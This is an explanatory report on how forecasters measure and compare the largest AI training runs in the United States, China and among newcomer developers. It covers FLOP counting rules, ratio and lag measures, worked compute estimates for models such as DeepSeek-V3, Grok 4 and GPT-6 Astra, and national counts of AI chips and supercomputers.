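# Forecasting who runs the largest AI training runs: the United States, China and new entrants

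## What counts as a country's or a newcomer's largest training run

In a training run, a developer uses data to produce a working AI model. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Computers feed the network examples, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

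Forecasters compare countries and companies by the largest run each has carried out. They focus mostly on the United States and China, but also ask how close newcomers (start-ups, governments, universities) can come to the developers with the largest runs. Most developers no longer publish the size of their runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. They first have to agree on what to count, whose run it is and how to express a gap between countries or developers.

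### The FLOP and the choice of yardstick

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model, where each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Older sources use the petaflop/s-day. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's definition of this unit as 10^15 operations per second for a day, which comes to about 8.6×10^19 FLOP. Because training compute varies so widely, forecasters often use orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

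In May 2018 the American laboratory OpenAI published a short analysis, generally called "AI and Compute", that did much to make training compute the usual yardstick. The case in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, as the piece is headed, was mostly practical. Progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and only computing power comes in a convenient unit. OpenAI also argued for counting compute per model, and against using the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because compute per model seemed the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. At the time, technical limits on running many chips in parallel kept a company with a great many chips from simply pouring them all into one model. This is why the largest run differs from the compute stock, which is all the AI chips that a country or company owns or can use at one time. (Analysts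 usually express a stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.)

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017. It put the doubling time at 3.4 months and noted that a doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold rise. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question with a background note, cites researchers who looked at a broader set of models in 2022 and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months.

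AlexNet also shows how people estimate such figures. Its developers wrote that training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming chips. OpenAI multiplied the chips' combined peak speed by 5.5 days and assumed that the run achieved 33 per cent of that speed, a share known as utilisation. This gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's additions and multiplications directly gave 0.0054. Both are about 5×10^17 FLOP. OpenAI claimed only that its figures in general were accurate to within a factor of two or three.

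This measure captures scale, and OpenAI acknowledged its limits in an appendix listing important results that took very little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI estimated the paper's compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/900 of its estimate for a machine-translation system on the main list.

### The counting rules of 2019 and what they leave out

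The 2018 analysis left questions unresolved that began to matter once people made predictions about the trend. Around the spring of 2019, a group of forecasters went through these questions one by one while preparing predictions for the website Metaculus on how fast the record would grow up to 2024. They used the term "largest experiment", as Carey (2018) had in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) still has "an AI experiment" in its title.

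The group settled on these rules:

- An experiment is the training of one particular system. The search over possible designs and the tuning of settings beforehand do not count.
- Every addition and every multiplication counts as one operation, whatever the numerical precision.
- The date of a run is the date of its first public announcement.

Where a developer gave no figure, the forecasters would sometimes accept an order-of-magnitude estimate. Otherwise they would wait for more information or accept that the question had no clear answer. These choices were sensible for 2019, and Epoch AI, the research institute whose database many forecasting questions now rely on, follows similar rules. But each choice has a drawback that has become more serious since then.

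Counting only the final training run can reduce a figure by four orders of magnitude. The 2018 analysis included Neural Architecture Search, a project in which a program tried 12,800 different networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all 12,800 as one result and arrived at 22 petaflop/s-days. Under the 2019 rule, only one network counts, which comes to about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days using OpenAI's own numbers.

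Few cases are that extreme, but developers still spend heavily on things other than the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a company with less compute finds it harder to run experiments and serve users, as well as to train bigger models. By its figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Two companies with final runs of the same size can therefore have research programmes of very different sizes.

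It has also become harder to say where "the final training" begins and ends. A modern language model first learns from a huge body of text, which is called pretraining, and is then adapted to particular tasks and behaviour, which is called fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of its database, defines training compute as the total for both stages. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a companion guide, adds that the total includes the compute used to train any pretrained base model that went into the new one. This makes sense for an established developer building on its own earlier model, but it can mislead badly when the developer is a newcomer. Suppose a start-up spends 10^23 FLOP adapting a freely available model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's rule would put the result at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the compute the start-up has shown it can use. Building on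 a base model is not unusual, since 709 of the 3,731 models in the database have one on record.

A count of neural-network operations can also leave out much of the computing used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The 2019 group noted that such training can need a lot of ordinary computing to simulate the environment in which the model practises. One participant thought that for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, this simulation had cost about ten times as much as the chips that trained the network.

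Ignoring precision keeps the count simple, but a multiplication of two 8-bit numbers then counts the same as one of two 32-bit numbers, although the 8-bit multiplication takes less circuitry and chips can do more of them per second. A developer can therefore raise its FLOP count by switching to shorter numbers, without adding chips. Epoch AI does not adjust for this. Comparisons between two countries become less reliable if developers in one of them switch earlier, or if their chips support different formats. A smaller problem is the "multiply-add", which chips perform in one step. Epoch AI counts it as two FLOP, and counting it as one halves the reported compute.

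Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, so a model that a company keeps to itself for a year after finishing it appears in the database a year late. The 2019 group already suspected that most large runs came to light only one to three years afterwards. The database also has compute figures for only 38 per cent of its entries. The record for a given date is therefore the largest run that outsiders know about and can estimate.

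### Difference, ratio and lag

Suppose the leader's largest run took A FLOP and the follower's took B. The gap can be stated as the difference, A − B. It can be stated as the compute ratio, R = A/B. Or it can be stated as the compute lag, the time between the leader's reaching a given training compute and the follower's reaching the same amount. (A capability lag is the same idea applied to measured performance, such as test scores, and need not have the same length.)

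The lag follows from the ratio once one knows how fast the leader's record has been growing. Let it multiply by a factor g every year. Then L years ago it stood at A divided by g^L, and the lag is the value of L for which that equals B:

A / g^L = B

g^L = A / B = R

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

In a hypothetical case, the leader has reached 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly the estimate for the largest known model in late 2025, and the follower has reached 5×10^25, a ratio of 10. If the leader's record has grown fivefold a year, the lag is ln(10)/ln(5), or 1.43 years, which is about 17 months. If it has grown threefold a year, the lag is about 25 months. The same ratio means a longer lag when growth is slower because the leader took longer to increase its record tenfold.

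The lag therefore depends on the growth rate, which is itself an estimate. A ratio of 10 would be a lag of 11 months with the 3.4-month doubling time of 2018, and 20 months with the six-month doubling time of 2022. When Epoch AI studied the compute of Chinese language models, it fitted trend lines with a breakpoint, which let the growth rate change at some date. Errors in the compute estimates also affect the lag. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90 per cent sure that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true value. At fivefold annual growth, a threefold error in the estimate for one of the two runs moves the lag by about eight months.

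If the two sides grow at different rates, there is more than one lag. Suppose the leader grows fivefold a year and the follower threefold. The leader passed the follower's present level 17 months ago, but the follower will need 25 months to reach the leader's present level. Both are lags under the definition above, at different amounts of compute, so anyone who quotes a lag should say which one they mean. Records also rise in steps, when somebody announces a bigger run, and the formula smooths these over. Where the dates are available, it is better to look up when the leader first passed the follower's level.

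The difference in FLOP is the least useful of the three measures, because it grows even when both sides grow at the same rate. If leader and follower in the invented case both grow fivefold in a year, their largest runs reach 2.5×10^27 and 2.5×10^26 FLOP. The difference also grows fivefold, from 4.5×10^26 to 2.25×10^27, but the ratio is still 10 and the lag is still 17 months. The difference can even grow while the follower catches up, as the table shows for a leader that grows threefold a year and a follower that grows fivefold.

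| | Leader (FLOP) | Follower (FLOP) | Difference (FLOP) | Ratio | Lag behind the leader's past record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 4.5×10^26 | 10 | 25 months |
| In one year | 1.5×10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.25×10^27 | 6 | 20 months |
| In two years | 4.5×10^27 | 1.25×10^27 | 3.25×10^27 | 3.6 | 14 months |

Someone who watched only the difference would see it grow sevenfold and conclude that the follower was losing badly.

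Forecasting questions do use the difference. In Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025), forecasters predict the gap in training compute between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. The median answer among 23 forecasters was 3.1×10^25 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative reports an estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. Even if the leading side made no further progress before 2030, a difference of 3.1×10^25 would put the other side only about 6 per cent behind, and any growth by the leading side would make that percentage smaller. The forecasters may expect near-parity, but it seems more likely that the unit or the answer range misled them. The range stops at 5×10^26, so a forecaster who expects a tenfold gap in 2030 has to put nearly all their probability in the open-ended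 top category, which holds 11 per cent of the crowd's probability.

### Whose run is it?

Companies train AI models, and a company's staff, chips and owners may be in different countries. A forecaster can assign a training run to a country in at least three ways: by headquarters (where the developer is based), by location (where the chips are) or by ownership (the home country of the developer's ultimate owner). All three give the same answer for an American company training in Texas. The table gives invented cases in which they differ.

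| Case | By headquarters | By location | By ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains in a Malaysian data centre | China | Malaysia | China |
| A London laboratory with a US parent company trains in Iowa | United Kingdom | United States | United States |
| An independent French start-up rents a US cloud company's chips in Norway | France | Norway | France |

The main data sources assign a model to a country based on its developer. Epoch AI records the country of the developing organisation and has a separate label, "Multinational", for organisations with ties to several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which draws on Epoch AI's data, uses the location of the authors' primary organisation. It counts the models above 10^23 FLOP that each country has produced, so a country can rank high by training many mid-sized models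 even if its largest run is far smaller than the record.

Some forecasting questions assign a training run to the country where it took place. The prediction market *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* resolves *yes* only if media reports specify that the run took place in China and include a valid calculation of its FLOP. A Chinese company's run in Malaysia would therefore not count in that market, but it would count as Chinese in Epoch AI's database. Two forecasters could give very different probabilities for "a Chinese run" of a given size and both be right under the rules of their own questions.

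The London case represents Google DeepMind, whose models can be hard to assign to a country. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has separate answers for US and non-US entities, and its instructions identify each group with a filter on Epoch AI's country field. The field must be exactly "United States of America" for US entities and must not contain the United States for non-US entities. Under a literal reading, a model whose entry lists both the United States and the United Kingdom passes neither filter and counts for neither group. The administrators could use their judgement, but a forecaster cannot know in advance what they would decide.

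DeepMind's ownership also matters when the comparison is between companies. In another prediction market, *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies*, work done inside DeepMind counts as an AI-specific company's, and work done in the rest of Google counts as Big Tech's. The market's creator added that the question might end without an answer if the line between the two had blurred by 2028 and the result depended on it.

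When a developer rents chips, its training run could also be credited to the owner of the hardware. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the start-up Ineffable Intelligence has signed only one compute deal, with Google Cloud, from June 2026. If the start-up trains a very large model there, the model would count as its own by both headquarters and ownership, but Google would still own the chips and could rent them to somebody else once the contract ends. Such a run is good evidence of how much computing a newcomer can pay for, but weak evidence of how much it owns.

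The right rule depends on the question. A run's location matters for working out which government could inspect or halt it, while the developer and the developer's owner matter for working out who will hold the finished model. The practical danger is mixing the rules, for instance by comparing a ratio of company runs from Epoch AI's database with a count of chips in China, because Chinese companies that train abroad add to the company figure but not to the chip count.

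### Who counts as a newcomer

Who counts as a newcomer depends on how one defines the incumbents, the developers already near the record. Writers of forecasting questions have used two definitions. One is a fixed list of names. For example, a 2023 question was whether any group other than Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic would announce a language model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 by the end of that year. The other is a moving threshold, under which a laboratory is leading if, within the last two years, it has carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time.

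A fixed list of incumbents is easy to apply and requires no compute figures, but it goes out of date quickly. xAI was not among the four names of 2023, yet two years later its Grok 4 was the largest model to date, according to estimates that the RAND Forecasting Initiative cites. That list would still classify xAI as a newcomer. Lists also differ between authors. FutureSearch, for example, contrasts "neolabs" with incumbents such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

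The moving threshold rises with the record, but it is much more generous than it sounds. If the record is 5×10^26 FLOP, a run of 5×10^24 qualifies today. An older run can be smaller still, because it is compared with the record at the time. If the record grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that just qualified two years ago did so with about 1/2,500 of the compute of today's record run. That laboratory is an incumbent under the rule, even though it is far from the frontier. The threshold also depends on compute figures that developers tend not to publish.

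A moving threshold also caps the answer to the question "how large a run will a newcomer manage by 2028?", because a newcomer that comes within a factor of 100 of the record stops being a newcomer. Applying the threshold once, on a stated date, and keeping the resulting list avoids this problem. The newcomers are then the organisations that did not qualify on, say, 1 January 2027, whatever they do afterwards.

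Epoch AI's "frontier" label is not a ready-made alternative, because it ranks models rather than countries or companies. The label applies to models in the top five by training compute at their release, although the overview page of the same documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), gives the top ten. Under either definition, one company with several large models can fill most of the places, and a rival with a run nearly as large can miss out.

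Any rule a forecaster picks should also cover takeovers. FutureSearch gives Ineffable Intelligence about a 25 per cent chance of an "acqui-hire", a deal in which a larger company buys a start-up mainly for its staff. If an incumbent bought a start-up this way and then trained a record model with the same team, the run would count as the incumbent's by ownership, but arguably still as the newcomer's by every other test.

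## Estimates of single training runs in the United States and China

A few developers announce the training compute of a model. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 in 2023. For nearly every other large model, outsiders have to estimate the figure. They can calculate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI uses the first method where it can, because the second usually involves a guess at utilisation.

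### Both methods, worked on DeepSeek-V3

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds up the results, which takes about two FLOP per parameter. In training, the computers must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more. The total is six FLOP per parameter per token:

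C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks. For these models, N should include only the active parameters, which are the ones a given token uses. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the count is 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and larger than any run that Epoch AI has estimated for a Chinese developer.

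The hardware count multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The technical report combines the number of chips and the training time into one figure, 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, compared with Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

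The peak speed depends on the length of the numbers. With 16-bit numbers, Denain and Wu put it at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which they use 1.513×10^15 FLOP per second.

| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Hardware count, 16-bit peak speed | 2.788×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89×10^14 × 0.15 to 0.35 | 1.5×10^24 to 3.5×10^24 |
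| Hardware count, 8-bit peak speed | 2.788×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.513×10^15 × 0.15 to 0.35 | 2.3×10^24 to 5.3×10^24 |

The operation count falls inside both hardware ranges, near the top of one and around the middle of the other. Epoch AI records 3.4×10^24 operations. Such estimates rarely agree more closely, but all the inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement mainly shows that the company's figures are consistent with each other. To understate its run consistently, a company would have to change its reported tokens and chip-hours by matching amounts.

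The formula is rarely the main source of error in these estimates. For example, Epoch AI added up the 2017 transformer's operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's 2018 figure, converted to the same unit, is 7.7×10^18.

### When the developer publishes neither input

xAI did not publish Grok 4's parameter count, training tokens or chip-hours. Epoch AI started from Grok 3, whose training resources were better known, and assumed a degree of scaling up from there. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. Epoch AI warns that much of this estimate depends on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

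Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 5×10^26 FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8×10^26 FLOP, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 57 per cent, which is above Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50 per cent. With that range, the same hours give 2.6×10^26 to 4.4×10^26 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the run could explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning would lower the figure further. The model generates large amounts of text during this training, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5 to 20 per cent for it. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation and half to pretraining at 40 per cent, the total would be 2.2×10^26 FLOP, less than half the published estimate.

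Epoch AI has also put the cost of the run at $490 million and its electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours. It calculated both numbers from the same 246 million hours, so neither is an independent check on the estimate.

Other closed models call for other clues. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI turned that into a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. When there is no such clue, Epoch AI falls back on test scores:

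1. It collects models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks (standard tests).
2. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. It reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score.
4. It takes the median of the results across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. They were too high for all three Chinese models tested individually: DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6, Qwen2.5-72B by 1.9 and Qwen2 by 1.1. The estimate for the largest Llama 3 model, from the American company Meta, was about a third too low. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and in a separate test the estimate for a smaller Llama 3 model was three times too high. Still,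 if Chinese developers get better scores from the same compute, this method will overstate the size of their runs, and one of the largest Chinese estimates depends on it.

Epoch AI's confidence labels correspond to 90 per cent ranges of a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The label is Confident for DeepSeek-V3 and Speculative for Grok 4, which taken literally puts Grok 4 between 1.6×10^25 and 1.6×10^28 FLOP. The upper end is not credible, since reaching it would take about 18 times the estimated chip-hours even with the chips running at full speed. The labels are broad classes, not intervals calculated for each model. Each label also covers the parameter count and the size of the training data, and reflects the least certain of the recorded values.

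Others tend to omit these labels when they use the numbers. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. To settle the question, it uses the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, regardless of its label.

### The largest estimated runs

The table combines Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP with its December 2025 model table, and uses the later figure where the two differ. The American rows are successive records, while the Chinese rows also include later flagship models that did not break the Chinese record. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro figure is an operation count based on the 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported.

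| Country | Date | Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | Hardware count from second-hand reports |
| US | December 2023 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^25 | Benchmark scores and known hardware |
| US | February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | 3.5×10^26 | Chips and time, from xAI's statements |
| US | July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | 5.0×10^26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
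| US | September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No estimate | |
| China | January 2024 | Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 1.2×10^25 | Operation count |
| China | August 2024 | Zhipu AI, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6×10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| China | 2024 | ByteDance, Doubao-pro | 2.5×10^25 | Operation count |
| China | April 2025 | Huawei, Pangu Ultra | 1.1×10^25 | Operation count |
| China | September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | 1.5×10^25 | Speculative |
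| China | 2026 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 9.4×10^24 | Operation count, pretraining only |

On these figures, no Chinese training run has exceeded the largest Chinese run of 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used nearly three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but less than GLM-4, which is more than two years older. Other Chinese developers may have done larger runs in 2026 that have not been estimated yet.

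Some of the estimates have changed considerably. The figure for Grok 3 fell from 4.6×10^26 in the mid-2025 list to 3.5×10^26 in the December table.

For the years before 2024, the best guide is the pair of trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in January 2025 to the training compute of the ten largest models at each date, one for China and one for the rest of the world. Compute grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached, which implies that the rest of the world led by a factor of about 2.9^2, or 8.4, in January 2025. Dividing by 4.8/2.9 for each earlier year gives a ratio of about 5.1 in January 2024, 3.1 in January 2023 and 1.9 in January 2022. The calculation cannot be extended back to 2020 because Chinese compute grew at a different rate before October 2021.

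The next table shows these ratios alongside those of the record runs. The lag is the time since the leader first passed the follower's current level.

| End of month | Ratio, from trend lines | Lag, from trend lines | Ratio, from record runs | Lag, from record runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 1.9 | 5 months | – | – |
| January 2023 | 3.1 | 9 months | – | – |
| January 2024 | 5.1 | 12 months | 4.2 | 11 months |
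| January 2025 | 8.4 | 16 months | 1.4 | 14 months |
| January 2026 | – | – | 14 | 26 months |

In January 2025 the two ratios differed by a factor of six. Measured by record runs, the United States and China were then almost level. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra is not counted as American, because Google DeepMind is based in London, the largest American run was about 3.8×10^25 and the ratio falls to 1.1. But the American record had not changed for over a year, and less than three weeks later Grok 3 raised the ratio to nearly 10. A ratio of record runs can be badly misleading just before a jump like this, whereas the trend lines smooth out such jumps.

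The trend-line result also depends on the choice of statistical fit. In another fit that Epoch AI considered, training compute grows 3.5-fold a year in China and 4.3-fold in the rest of the world, and China is about a year and a half behind. The ratio of the rest of the world's compute to China's is then about 3.5 in January 2022 and 6.5 in January 2025. Depending on the fit, the gap therefore either nearly doubled or grew more than fourfold in those three years. Epoch AI took a middle view in April 2026, writing in its newsletter that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so".

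It seems fairly certain that the gap is widening, since both fits and the record runs after February 2025 show this. The gap's present size is much less certain.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing figures for 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the model's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. There appears to be no public estimate of the run's training compute. On 22 September, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

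An operation count is impossible for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, leaves out the number of parameters and gives the amount of text data only as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands. DeepSeek-V3, with its 14.8 trillion tokens, would fall into the same band.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, citing a post by Nvidia's chief executive. The article's headline gives 100,000 chips, which agrees with OpenAI's own statement, but its text gives 100,000 server racks, each of which would hold 72 chips. Each chip can do about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them can do about 2.5×10^20. The length of the run is unknown, but Epoch AI argues that training for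 more than about nine months makes little economic sense.

| Length of run | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20% | 2.6×10^26 |
| 90 days | 40% | 7.8×10^26 |
| 270 days | 50% | 2.9×10^27 |

These figures are illustrative. The highest is eleven times the lowest, and a run with 8-bit numbers could exceed them all. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would pass 10^27 FLOP after 116 days, so a forecaster cannot tell from public facts whether OpenAI has already crossed the threshold in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question.

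The next table shows how this affects the ratio. In the lowest case, Astra would be smaller than Grok 4, so the American record would stay at 5×10^26. The last column covers the case where a Chinese developer has carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP that no one outside knows about.

| Largest US run (FLOP) | China at 2.5×10^25 (Doubao-pro) | China at 3.6×10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | China at 10^26 (hypothetical) |
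|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| 7.8×10^26 | 31 | 22 | 8 |
| 2.9×10^27 | 116 | 81 | 29 |
| **Lag in October 2026** | **34 months** | **34 months** | **20 months** |

The ratio ranges from 5 to 116, but the lag is the same in every row. American developers passed both Chinese runs with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and they passed 10^26 with Grok 3, the first run of that size in Epoch AI's data. New information about Astra would not change those dates. Forecasters who want a figure for 2026 that does not depend on OpenAI's secrecy should therefore use the lag and focus on learning about the largest Chinese runs.

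### Who discloses and who does not

Training compute is easiest to estimate when developers publish their models' parameters, and many of the developers who do so are Chinese. In Epoch AI's table of December 2025, the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking all have compute figures labeled Confident or Likely. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have none. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters are public, has a Confident estimate, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has no figure.

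The four Chinese models with good estimates all took between 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP. The largest Chinese estimates are for models whose developers have not released the parameters, such as Doubao-pro and Qwen3-Max. Comparing Grok 4 with only the well-documented Chinese models would give a compute ratio of over 100, which is several times too high.

Undisclosed American runs would instead raise the true ratio if any were larger than Grok 4. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have recent flagship models without estimates, so the American figure is best treated as a minimum. The Chinese figure is less clearly a minimum, because it is based on benchmark scores and may be too high. Both points suggest that the true ratio is more likely above 14 than below it, although a large secret run in China would outweigh them.

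Epoch AI's search for large models could miss a run like that. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, of which only ByteDance is Chinese. To find other Chinese models, it looked for high scores on two Chinese leaderboards. This method would miss a mediocre model trained with a lot of compute, or one that was never released. Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese models may be weaker in general, but believes the problem is limited for the largest ones.

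### What the count leaves out

Developers usually publish the number of pretraining tokens, so an operation count often covers pretraining alone. This hardly mattered when pretraining took about 100 times as much compute as all later training, as it typically did until recently, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's table lists DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3 in this way, at 4.0×10^24 FLOP, 18 per cent more than DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for a much larger share of the compute in some later models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of training is growing tenfold every four months, a pace that cannot last long.

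Leaving out training after pretraining can skew a comparison between countries. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours are meant to cover all of its training, while the 9.4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pretraining. If DeepSeek used as much compute again on later training, the ratio of Grok 4's training compute to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would fall from 53 to 27.

Training on the output of other models raises a different problem. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce some of Astra's training data. Developers can also train on a rival's output, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's case. Epoch AI thinks these exchanges may have yielded as many as 100 billion tokens.

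Producing that text takes little compute. A model needs about two FLOP per active parameter to generate a token, so if the Claude model had 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure, since Anthropic does not publish the real one), generating 100 billion tokens would take 2×10^22 FLOP. That is about 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. Training the rival's model may have taken 10^26 FLOP, and counting that compute would multiply the Chinese developer's total several times.

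A comparison of who can carry out the largest runs should exclude compute from another developer's run, as it should for a start-up's borrowed base model. But the resulting figure is a weaker guide to how good the model is, because its developer got some of the benefit of that other run.

### The newest model may not be the largest

A company's latest flagship model is not always its largest training run. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was about six months older.

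OpenAI chose a model smaller than GPT-4.5 for economic reasons. With the new reasoning techniques, a developer could match a model's performance using roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more specially designed training data and more time, and it faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the next generation's training runs to exceed GPT-4.5's again, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run supports this.

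Epoch AI's own estimates do not show the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Its mid-2025 list gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently inferred from benchmark scores, and its December table gives 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low, because the September analysis puts that model's cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which suggests a much larger run.

The choice of model can change the ratio between countries more than any of the refinements above. A forecaster comparing flagship models in late 2025 could have found a ratio of 4.4 using GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, or 33 using Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

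## Counts of chips and data centres by country

A developer can keep the size of a training run secret, but chips are harder to hide because a few manufacturers make nearly all of them, customs offices record many of them, and the largest data centres are visible from space. Analysts have therefore tried to estimate each country's compute stock, which limits the size of its largest run. Their estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because different analysts count different things. Official Chinese figures are much higher.

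### Lists of known sites

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched the web, existing lists and company announcements, and recorded each machine's chips, owner and location. To be included, a machine had to be on a single campus and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new machine needed roughly 2,000 comparable chips to qualify.

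The United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in this dataset and China had 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. They still believe the distribution is broadly representative, which requires that they found about the same fraction everywhere. If they found 20 per cent of American capacity, 10 per cent of Chinese capacity and 15 per cent of the rest, the true shares would be 63 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for China. If the American and Chinese fractions were swapped, the shares would be 84 and 8 per cent.

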